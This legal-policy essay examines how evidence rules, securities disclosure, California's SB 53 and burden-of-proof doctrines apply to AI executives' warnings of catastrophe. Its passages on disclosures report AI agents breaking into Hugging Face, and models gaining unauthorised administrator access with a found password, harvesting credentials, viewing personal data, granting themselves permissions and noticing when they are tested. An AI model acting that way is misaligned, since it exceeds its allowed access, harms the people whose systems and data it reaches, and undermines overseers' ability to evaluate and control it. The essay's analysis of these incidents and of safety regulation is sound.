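Suppose a customer falls down a shop's stairs and the owner installs a handrail the next day. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, the customer can't use the handrail to prove that the owner was negligent or that the stairs were defective. The drafters considered such a repair weak evidence of fault, since a careful owner may also improve his stairs after an accident. More importantly, they did not want to discourage repairs. The customer may still use the handrail for another purpose, such as showing that a handrail was feasible if the owner denies it.

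In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court doubted the second reason. It refused to apply California's version of the rule to strict-liability claims, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove negligence. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and invite many more lawsuits just to keep one improvement out of evidence. That argument is weaker for public warnings, because a company may lose nothing by canceling an interview.

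Rule 407 would cover some of what OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If Hugging Face sued in federal court, it could not use OpenAI's later pause in training to prove that OpenAI had been careless in July. Many courts would not apply the rule to OpenAI's published report on the break-in, because they hold that investigating an accident doesn't count as a safety measure. The rule is even less likely to cover Altman's and Amodei's interviews, which came before any catastrophe and made no product safer.

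Rule 408 protects settlement talks. If OpenAI's lawyers told Kristie Carrier's lawyers during negotiations that the company should have tested ChatGPT longer, she could not use the remark to prove her claim. Under the older common law she often could, unless the lawyers had phrased it hypothetically or added "without prejudice". The rule's drafters thought the common law approach made even lawyers afraid to speak freely. But the rule covers only talks about a claim that somebody already disputes, so it would not protect Altman's remarks at the Airbnb conference, which were not part of settlement talks.

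Apology statutes protect people who express sympathy after an accident, so they would not cover an executive's warning about a future catastrophe, which has no victims yet. Massachusetts passed the first in 1986, and most states now have one. California's, section 1160 of the Evidence Code, covers sympathy offered to an injured person or the family. "I am so sorry about your daughter" is inadmissible as proof of liability, but "we should have tested it longer" is not protected, even if the speaker says both together. A few states, including Colorado, also protect a doctor's admission of fault.

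Under federal product-safety law, by contrast, a company that learns its consumer product may have a dangerous defect must report this to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, generally within 24 hours. Under the commission's regulations, the company doesn't have to admit that the product is defective and may expressly deny it. Unless the commission takes further action, it usually can't publish the report without the company's agreement. Failing to report can be a crime. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives of failing to promptly report that their companies' dehumidifiers were catching fire.

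Under this arrangement, the company must hand over the facts but may contest the legal conclusion. It does not require courts to exclude the report. It also does not cover an interview, since no law required anyone to tell Axios's audience the odds of disaster.

Congress could extend one of these protections to public warnings, but then an executive who warned to attract investors would keep the publicity, and plaintiffs would lose the chance to question him about the warning.

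### Does protection make people more candid?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed. In *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), the economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu used a federal register of malpractice payments to compare states that passed apology laws with states that didn't, before and after the laws took effect. After a state passed a law, the number of claims that ended in a payment rose by about 15 percent relative to the other states, and payments in the most serious cases fell. Ho and Liu concluded that apologies helped patients and doctors settle sooner.

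Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi reached a gloomier conclusion in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). They obtained eight years of records from an insurer that covered 90 percent of the doctors in one specialty nationwide. For doctors who don't regularly perform surgery, apology laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. For surgeons, the laws made little difference. A patient can learn from an apology that something went wrong, and although she can't quote it in court, she can look for other evidence. That may happen less with surgeons, whose patients more often know already.

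The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they counted different claims. The federal register lists only claims that led to a payment, so the 15 percent increase could include extra claims as well as faster ones. The insurer's records also included claims that ended with no payment, but they covered a single specialty. I trust the later study more on lawsuits, but I don't trust either very much on candour, because neither counted apologies. If doctors apologised no more often than before, the laws can't have worked in the way proposed in either study.

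The University of Michigan's hospitals are a useful comparison. They began admitting errors and offering compensation before Michigan had an apology law, so they did not need a rule of evidence to start talking. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The programme may not explain the whole drop, because claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan and the study had no comparison hospital.

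Danish air traffic controllers are a better test because somebody counted their reports. In 2001 Denmark made controllers' reports of their own mistakes confidential and mostly free of punishment, and made failing to report an offence. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked in Danish air traffic control, wrote in 2003 that reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The protection and the duty to report began together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The controllers were also describing events they had seen, not forecasting.

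The threat of lawsuits has had little visible effect on AI executives' warnings, though nobody can count the warnings they decided not to give. Amodei gave his 10 to 25 percent range a few months after the first class action quoted Altman against OpenAI. Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI less than three weeks after the nonprofits sued, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Altman softened his language in late 2023, but he also had customers to reassure.

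Anthropic itself seems to regard political retaliation as a serious risk of speaking out. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's, the company told investors in its share-sale documents that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa trouble for its staff. A rule that kept Amodei's interviews out of court would not protect him from any of this.

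### What a company must tell its investors

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time has much less freedom to stay silent. It must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including a section on the main risks of investing. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or misleads them by leaving something out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

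Lawyers write risk-factor sections broadly because investors sue over dangers a company left out, and rarely over ones that never materialised. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the SEC's staff can also ask for more detail during their review, so a paragraph may reflect a regulator's question more than an executive's fear. The SEC discourages generic warnings and requires a short summary if the section exceeds 15 pages, but many companies' sections still run far longer.

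Even so, risk factor sections contain some useful information. John Campbell and colleagues found in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014) that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that investors responded to the disclosures.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing. The public version followed on 26 October, with amendments on 2 and 10 November. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing and quoted Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that long lists are common. SpaceX, which sold shares earlier in the year, devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to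 Humanity'*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words long, more than four times as long as Meta's had been, at 15,600.

The difference in length doesn't show that Elon Musk is less worried than Amodei. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells internet access, and the two companies' lawyers may have different habits.

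The October version already included the warning that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, though the nonprofits took it from the November amendment. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the next point in the filing is that Anthropic could face large uninsured losses. This is a warning to shareholders about who would pay, and it is true even if a catastrophe is very unlikely.

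According to Athrappully (2026), the nonprofits' complaint of 12 November cited the version filed two days earlier. Executives who worry that their candour will end up in court can point to how quickly this happened. But leaving the sentence out would not have protected Anthropic from litigation, because an investor who later lost money in an uninsured disaster would have sued over the omission.

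Anthropic's S-1 was more guarded about extinction than its chief executive has been. It referred to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company acknowledged the concern exists even "within our organization". Newsbeast says the company attributed the warning to researchers and policymakers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down. In court, a company that reports what others fear has not clearly adopted that fear, so the S-1 warning may be a weaker party admission than Amodei's interview.

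Securities law also gives a company little reason to be frank about extinction. If AI killed everyone, thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Nobody would be left to sue over a missing warning. The legal pressure comes from smaller disasters, in which investors survive but lose money. Bhaskar Chakravorti makes a related complaint in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), arguing that the company says little about the risks to everyone else.

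The website The State of AI argues that Anthropic could once discuss existential risk with little consequence, and that liability has now made its warnings more serious. But liability also makes warning the safe choice for executives, whatever they believe. The warnings did not visibly frighten investors either. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* mentions reports that investors had ordered six times as many shares as were available. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) says the share price would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion.

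### Risks that have already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Facebook told investors in its 2016 annual report that outsiders could misuse its users' data, although it knew by then that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let shareholders sue over the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

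Other courts are more forgiving. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), another appeals court reasoned that a risk section is about the future, so nobody would read it as a report on what has already gone wrong. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where the stricter approach applies. Both cases involved companies that were already public and were brought under a different antifraud law, but section 11 also covers misleading omissions.

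This gives a careful company a strong reason to disclose incidents as incidents. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and viewed someone's personal information. The company reported no sign that any of the four had been pursuing aims other than the work it had set them. According to Bloomberg Law, it also wrote that models had been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given".

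These passages are better evidence than the sentence about existential risk, for the same reason that Kansas's list of incidents is better evidence than a forecast. Anthropic also had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing break-in. International Business Times quotes another example from the draft prospectus, in which Anthropic conceded that models may realise they are being tested and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

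Congress added another reason for caution in 1995, when it created a safe harbour for forecasts. A public company that predicts its revenue, for example, is usually safe from private lawsuits if it labels the prediction as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings. The usual justification is that a new company has no record of dealing with public investors, so they have less to check its promises against.

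Anthropic could therefore not rely on this protection for any forecasts in its prospectus. It could still rely on an older doctrine, under which judges ask whether specific warnings kept an optimistic forecast from misleading anyone, so the warnings in the prospectus help to protect its optimistic forecasts. In their letter to investors, quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), the founders wrote that they want to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

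### California's rule against false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses the danger to the public. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model behaving in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

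Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. When they release a new advanced model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The law also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This applies to interviews as well as official reports, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who honestly gives a high estimate of the risk faces little legal risk. In principle, a company could also break the law by exaggerating, for example by calling its model a threat to humanity while privately thinking it harmless.

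Amodei's 25 percent would be a poor test case because he was talking about how things might go with AI in general, but the rule concerns a developer's own models. A reassurance such as "our model cannot help anyone build a weapon" would be a much better test case, because investigators could compare it with the company's tests.

Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is small for a large AI company. Anthropic reported $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. The law also exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal models from public-records requests. This secrecy may make companies more candid with the state, as it seems to have done with Danish controllers, but voters won't be able to read what the companies submit.

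SB 53 also protects employees who handle serious safety risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about its work if they reasonably believe it poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection doesn't clearly extend to posts on X. A federal court would probably admit Evan Hubinger's post against Anthropic. That gives any AI company a reason to tell its researchers to stop posting, so if lawsuits do silence people, they may silence employees before chief executives.

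### Is compelled candour better evidence?

A duty to disclose makes a general warning weaker evidence and an omission stronger evidence. In the earlier invented example, a voluntary warning raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10 to about 13 percent, and silence lowered it to about 8 percent.

Suppose a company must disclose its risks, and its lawyers include a warning about catastrophe with probability 0.99 if the executives believe in the danger and 0.9 if they don't. With the other numbers unchanged, the likelihood ratio of a warning is 0.963/0.936, or about 1.03, and the listener's estimate rises only to 10.3 percent. If the warning is missing, the ratio is 0.037/0.064 and her estimate falls to about 6 percent. She should therefore notice when a company omits the warning, but few companies will.

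Specific facts are different, because a company has no reason to report that its models broke into something if they never did. A legal duty to disclose break-ins is clearly better than relying on companies to volunteer this information, because a company that stays silent risks a penalty. The duty works best if an outsider can discover the omission through logs, former employees or a victim such as Hugging Face.

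These laws do much less for forecasts. A regulator can punish a company for hiding a test result, but it can hardly prove that a chief executive's true estimate was 25 percent when he wrote "could". None of the laws requires anyone to state a probability of human extinction. Amodei gave his estimate voluntarily, when an interviewer asked.

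## Where does the comparison with a courtroom fail in policy argument?

A court uses a party's words to settle a dispute between that party and an opponent, whereas a legislature makes rules for everyone, including people who have never said anything about AI. An executive's warning is therefore less useful to lawmakers than campaigners hope. It is a good reason to investigate the executive's company or require it to show that its systems are safe, but it can't establish how large the danger is or which remedy would reduce it.

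### Evidence without a hearsay rule

Legislatures don't apply the hearsay rule, so a senator can read Altman's 2015 remark into the record, and lawmakers only have to decide how much weight it deserves. Most agencies don't apply the rule either, although a few, such as the National Labor Relations Board, must follow the courts' rules of evidence where practicable.

The worries behind the hearsay rule still matter when decision-makers consider hearsay. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), Pedro Perales, a San Antonio truck driver, claimed disability benefits after hurting his back at work. His own doctor testified that he was totally and permanently disabled. The hearing examiner rejected the claim, relying heavily on written reports by doctors who did not testify. One of them wrote that he had not seen a patient exaggerate so obviously in a long time. An appeals court thought that such reports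 could not outweigh live witnesses when nothing else corroborated them and the claimant had objected. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that hearsay is admissible in these hearings "up to the point of relevancy" and that the reports could be enough to support a decision against Perales.

The justices gave reasons for trusting these particular reports. An executive's estimate of catastrophe compares badly on most of them:

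| Why the Court trusted the doctors' reports | How an executive's estimate compares |
|---|---|
| The doctors had no stake in the result | New rules could cost his company money or protect it from rivals |
| Each doctor had examined Perales | He may have seen test results, but nobody can examine a system that doesn't exist yet |
| They used accepted tests and recorded their findings | Amodei published no calculation for his 25 percent |
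| Five specialists examined him separately and agreed | Executives know each other and have read many of the same books |
| Perales could have summoned the doctors for questioning | Lawmakers can summon the executive |

The last row favours lawmakers, because a congressional committee can ask Amodei how he reached his figure and demand the internal documents behind it. Perales lost partly because he had not used his right to summon the doctors, and a committee that quotes Amodei's 25 percent figure without questioning him misses a similar opportunity.

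Justice Douglas argued in dissent that hearsay alone should not defeat a claim, and California law is closer to his view. In a formal hearing before a California agency, hearsay can supplement other evidence, but if a party objects, it can't support a finding by itself unless a civil court would admit it. So Amodei's estimate could probably support a finding against Anthropic, as a party's own statement, but not one against Google.

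Lawmakers also tend to work from quotations of quotations. The philosopher John Locke warned in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that testimony gets weaker the further it is from its source. He complained that some people instead trust an opinion more because many others have repeated it. Journalists, campaigners and lawyers have repeated several versions of Altman's line about the end of the world for more than a decade, but all the versions come from a single remark.

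### Facts about the parties and facts about the world

In 1942 the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis named two kinds of fact that courts deal with. Adjudicative facts concern the parties. The drafters' notes in *Rules of Evidence* quote Davis's description of them as facts about "who did what, where, when, how, and with what motive or intent". Legislative facts are the general facts that judges and lawmakers rely on when deciding what the law should be.

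Whether Amodei said 25 percent at the Axios summit and whether OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week, as Florida alleges, are adjudicative facts. Whether advanced AI could kill everyone is a legislative fact when a lawmaker asks in order to write a statute, and the answer doesn't depend on who is in court.

Davis thought trial procedure suited adjudicative facts because each party can answer the other's account with rebuttal evidence and cross-examination. A party's own statement is useful for such facts because people usually know what they did. But they have no such special knowledge of general facts, which are also rarely beyond dispute. The notes mention a 1958 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let one spouse testify against the other in a criminal trial, reasoning that this would "be likely to destroy almost any marriage". If one husband had conceded that his own marriage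 would survive such testimony, the Court would have learned almost nothing about marriage in general.

Lawyers disagree about where legislative facts begin and who should find them. Proctor (2024), in *Rethinking Legislative Facts*, gives the causes of the opioid epidemic in Ohio as an example, and proposes that courts drop Davis's category. A judge would instead treat a fact as a question of law if he needs it to decide what the law is, and as a question of fact if he needs it to apply the law to the parties. Proctor is writing about federal courts, but the four nonprofits in San Francisco would probably fare no better under her approach. They want a judge to apply existing California law to five companies, so they would have to prove the danger like any other disputed fact. A legislator who proposes a new statute only has to convince enough colleagues of the danger to pass the bill.

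Predictions are even harder to assess. A lawmaker can check whether seat-belt laws save lives by comparing states that have them with states that don't. No state has had an AI catastrophe, so to judge that risk she has to reason from smaller incidents, laboratory tests and analogies with other technologies.

Laws also affect people who had no part in the dispute. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that landowners had a right to a hearing before the city charged them individually for paving their street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it held that they had no such right when Colorado raised the valuation of all the taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. Justice Holmes wrote that it was impractical to give every affected person a hearing, and that people were protected by their power over those who make the rules.

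A statute freezing advanced AI would affect university researchers, small developers and patients hoping for new medicines, none of whom made Amodei's 25 percent estimate of the danger. A court would not let a plaintiff use that estimate as an admission by Google, and these people have less to do with Anthropic than Google does. Lawmakers who want to restrict them need reasons that do not depend on Amodei's estimate.

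### Arguing from a man's own concessions

Locke used *argumentum ad hominem* to mean pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". The phrase now usually means a personal attack, but Locke's meaning is closer to cross-examination. He thought this kind of argument could show that an opponent was wrong without showing that the person making it was right, which requires proofs drawn from the subject itself.

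Much of the popular case against the AI companies is an *ad hominem* argument in Locke's sense. Goudarzi asked in 2023 why anybody would keep improving a technology that caused them grave fears, and suggested that it might be time to slow down. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* gives readers a choice between dismissing Altman as unserious and believing the executives' claim that they could end the world.

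These writers have found a real tension between fearing AI and building it, but it may mean either that an executive should stop building AI or that he was never afraid of it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington whom Goudarzi quotes, drew roughly the second conclusion. She compared the warnings to a shout of "Look a monster!", meant to distract people from what the companies were already doing, such as stealing data and using too much energy. A campaigner can't refute Bender by quoting Altman, because she hasn't conceded what Altman has. The campaigner would have to show her evidence about AI systems.

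The argument is fair against Altman himself. If OpenAI's lobbyists called a safety bill absurd, a senator could press them with his signature on the 2023 statement. Locke allowed that showing a man his error might make him more willing to accept the truth. A company that has to reconcile its statements in public may also reveal some of the evidence behind them.

Longaker writes in *The Unethical Ad Hominem* that Locke tolerated arguments from an opponent's concessions in the public debates over religious toleration, but objected on ethical grounds to guilt by association. Both sides of the AI debate are prone to guilt by association. Some campaigners treat Amodei's estimate of the odds of catastrophe as the whole industry's, while some sceptics dismiss anyone who fears extinction because AI companies claim to fear it too.

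### Who has to prove what

Campaigners argue that, after so many warnings, the companies should have to prove that AI is safe. Lawyers would divide that demand into two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a judge or jury to decide an issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince them, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

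An admission can help a plaintiff meet the burden of production. Suppose she has to show that AI poses a serious risk, and her only evidence is Amodei's estimate. A judge might let the jury consider it. Anthropic would then be wise to respond, but it would not have to prove that AI is safe. It could call no witnesses and still win if the jury found the estimate unconvincing.

What the plaintiff has to prove also matters. In most civil cases, she must show that her claim is more likely true than not. A 25 percent estimate, even from a perfect judge of the danger, therefore helps the defence if she claims that AI will cause a catastrophe, but it strongly supports her if she claims only that the risk exceeds 1 percent. Lawmakers can write a statute that asks whether the risk exceeds such a threshold, which may be the best use they could make of Amodei's estimate.

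Companies can concede that something is dangerous without taking on the burden of persuasion. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a federal agency's stricter limit on workers' exposure to benzene. Nobody seriously disputed that benzene could cause leukaemia at high doses. But the leading opinion held that the agency first had to show a significant risk at the level the old limit allowed, and that the industry did not have to prove that level safe.

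Legislatures can shift the burden of proof by statute. From 1938, an American company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the agency did not object in time. Congress went further in 1962 in response to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Under that year's drug amendments, a company must supply substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that a new drug works, and it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. These requirements apply to every company, whatever its executives have said about its products.

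Judges can shift the burden of proof too. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Without requiring a confession from either hunter, the California Supreme Court made each prove that the shot was not his, because both had been careless and the victim had no way of finding out who had hit him.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not require proof of carelessness, but an injured person still has to prove that the activity harmed her. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), the court held an exterminator liable on this basis after he released hydrocyanic acid gas in the basement of a building and a man who worked upstairs fell ill.

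An executive's words could help a plaintiff argue that AI is an abnormally dangerous activity, because judges commonly ask whether reasonable care can eliminate the danger. If a company says that nobody knows how to control its systems reliably, the plaintiff will quote it. But judges also ask how common the activity is and how much it benefits the community, and she needs other evidence on those questions.

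### The affirmative-safety argument

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators put the burden of proof on companies that develop high-risk AI. A regulator would list the main categories of risk and set the highest acceptable probability for each. The developer would have to show that its activities kept each risk below the limit. In the paper's illustrative figures, the limit is 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock and 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control.

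The developer could use evidence from testing how a model behaves, from studying its internal workings, and from the way it trained the model. The developer would also have to show that it could protect its models from thieves, that its staff took safety seriously, and that it had plans for an emergency.

Wasil and colleagues begin with warnings, including the 2023 statement about extinction and Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent. But they justify the burden by comparison with other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect serious damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights, and Feynman said that avoiding disaster so far did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless they completely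 understood the problem.

The argument is that advanced AI could do enormous harm, its developers don't fully understand it, and other industries with these features have to demonstrate safety before they operate. The comparison with those industries is the weakest part. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a core will fail because they know the parts and have records of how often pumps and valves break. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems escaping control. The paper itself acknowledged in 2024 that research into the internal workings of AI models could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that formal guarantees for the most advanced systems were rare.

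If no company can produce the required evidence, a duty to demonstrate safety amounts to a ban until one can. Some advocates would welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban. The illustrative limits also need more detail before a company could follow them. The paper gives no period, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is quite different from the same risk over a model's lifetime.

A developer's estimate adds less to this argument than its place in the introduction suggests. It helps show that AI belongs with reactors rather than with products like word processors, but test results and incidents show this better. The estimate matters more once the company bears the burden of proof. Amodei's 25 percent is 25,000 times the illustrative limit for loss of control, and a regulator could reasonably refuse approval until Anthropic explained the gap. Anthropic might answer that he was talking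 about AI in general, including other companies' systems and future ones. It would then have to give a figure for its own model, which the regulator would need in any case.

An executive's estimate of the risk of catastrophe should not determine which companies must prove that their systems are safe. If the requirement applied only to companies whose executives warn of catastrophe, Anthropic would need approval while Meta might not, and every other company would learn to play down the risk.

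Campaigners for such a rule should also avoid another argument Locke described, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in which someone demands that an opponent accept his claim or produce a better proof. "You can't prove that AI is safe, so it must be dangerous" is an example. A licensing law doesn't depend on this argument, just as the FDA can refuse to approve a drug because the company's trials are too small, without concluding that the drug is harmful.

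### From a danger to a remedy

People who take the executives' warnings seriously disagree about what to do about them. Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023, and the nonprofits want a freeze. Gizmodo suggests that if someone testified to having made a tool that could end the world, you would expect him to be arrested.

Proving that something is dangerous does not settle what to do about it. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, which was known to be deadly. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. The statute required the agency to choose the least burdensome rule that would adequately protect against the risk, and Congress did not remove that requirement until 2016.

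With AI, the people who concede the danger often dispute the remedy. Altman wrote in 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, but added that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". Amodei has said that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". On this view, if a careful company slows down, a careless company or a hostile government will develop powerful AI first.

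This belief is very convenient for someone who runs an AI company. A campaigner may reasonably trust the half of Altman's statement that hurts him and doubt the half that helps him, much as the Supreme Court did with Harris's confession in *Williamson*. But the half that helps him may still be true, and lawmakers have to find out whether it is.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if all the companies carry on as they are, 12 percent if one careful company stops and a careless rival takes its place, and 4 percent if a law makes everyone slow down. Lawmakers need to know how much each measure would change the risk, and they can't learn that from an executive's estimate of 10 percent. They would need evidence about how far behind the rivals are and whether those rivals would slow down too.

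Lawmakers also have to consider the harm a measure would cause. Amodei gave a 75 percent chance of things going "really, really well", and if that includes new treatments for disease, some people will die waiting for them during a long delay. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug amendments had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Other researchers disputed his findings, but patients do lose out when useful drugs are delayed or never developed. Slowing AI could still be right, since people killed in a catastrophe couldn't benefit from new treatments, but lawmakers have to weigh the harm from delay as well as the 25 percent risk.

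### How little evidence a legislature needs

Advocates can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that legislatures don't need proof. In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Beach Communications, Inc., et al* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required some cable television systems, but not others, to obtain a local franchise. Companies that used a single satellite dish to serve several separately owned buildings complained that the distinction was irrational. The Court held that a law on social or economic policy survives if any reasonably conceivable facts could justify it. Legislators may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and a challenger has to rule out every conceivable justification.

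The Court's decision that Congress can regulate cable television on the basis of speculation implies that judges should also let it regulate AI partly on the basis of a warning from the head of Anthropic. But the decision would also protect a law that exempted AI companies from regulation on the speculation that AI is harmless. The Court was explaining when judges should leave a law alone, and a foolish law can meet that standard.

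The test is also stricter when a law burdens a fundamental right. A year later, in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court considered a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. Because the law affected speech, the government had to show that the harms it cited were "real, not merely conjectural". The Court upheld the law in 1997, by five votes to four, after the parties had gathered much more evidence. An AI company would probably argue that a limit on what its chatbot may tell people is a limit on speech. That argument would be harder to make against a rule requiring the company to protect its models from theft.

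Agencies have less freedom than Congress. When an agency makes a rule, it must normally explain how the evidence supports the rule, and a court can send the rule back if the explanation is poor. If the agency's only explanation was that "the chief executive said 25 percent", it would probably lose in court.

Advocates do best when they ask for a measure that fits their evidence. An investigation requires very little evidence. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information on mere suspicion that the law is being broken, or "even just because it wants assurance that it is not". Lawmakers have similar freedom to hold hearings, and a public warning from the head of an AI company is more than enough reason to hold one.

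A duty to demonstrate safety would burden the company more, but a company that met it could keep operating. The warnings are reasonably good support for such a duty, especially if lawmakers can also cite incidents like those Anthropic reported to investors. A freeze would place the greatest burden on people who made no such admission. To justify it, lawmakers would need much better evidence that the danger is near and that a freeze would reduce it.

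As Wasil and colleagues point out, the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks recommends that a company stop developing a system when "catastrophic risks are present", until it can manage them. Some campaigners may cite this, along with Amodei's admission of a catastrophic risk, to argue directly for the freeze. But the framework doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe has to be, so the two sides would still be arguing about the number.

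### Experts, notice and licence applications

Other legal rules, such as those on expert witnesses, suit the executives' warnings better than the rule on admissions does. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word.

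California courts are wary of ambitious forecasts too. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants claimed that a botched clinical trial had cost it up to about $1 billion in future profits. Its expert assumed the company would become one of the industry's leaders, and the California Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that his testimony was too speculative for a jury to hear. A judge would probably exclude Amodei's 25 percent estimate for similar reasons if someone offered it as expert opinion.

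Lawmakers would do well to ask the questions that judges ask about experts. They could ask Amodei how he knows what he claims, instead of what he stood to lose by claiming it, and they could ask Jensen Huang the same about his remark on microwave ovens. But they shouldn't exclude testimony for lacking a reliable method, as judges can, because they may have to act before anyone has a reliable method for forecasting an AI catastrophe. If they ignored every uncertain forecast, they would in effect be assuming that the danger was zero.

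A warning can put lawmakers on notice even if it is inaccurate. They have received many, so they could hardly claim after a disaster that nobody had told them. That gives them a reason to find out more now, but it doesn't help them decide what to do with what they find.

The closest model is probably a licence application. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor has to describe the accidents that could happen and show how its design would prevent or contain them. Regulators use the description to decide what to ask next, rather than treating it as a confession, and federal rules require the information to be complete and accurate in every important respect. Mentioning an accident that the company can prevent doesn't count against it, but candour doesn't make up for an unsafe design.

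If Congress required a licence for the most advanced AI systems, Anthropic would have to say which system it was worried about, how that system might escape control, what its tests had found and what result would make it stop. Outside specialists could then check the answers, whether or not they trusted Amodei. The regulator would send back an application that gave only a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".
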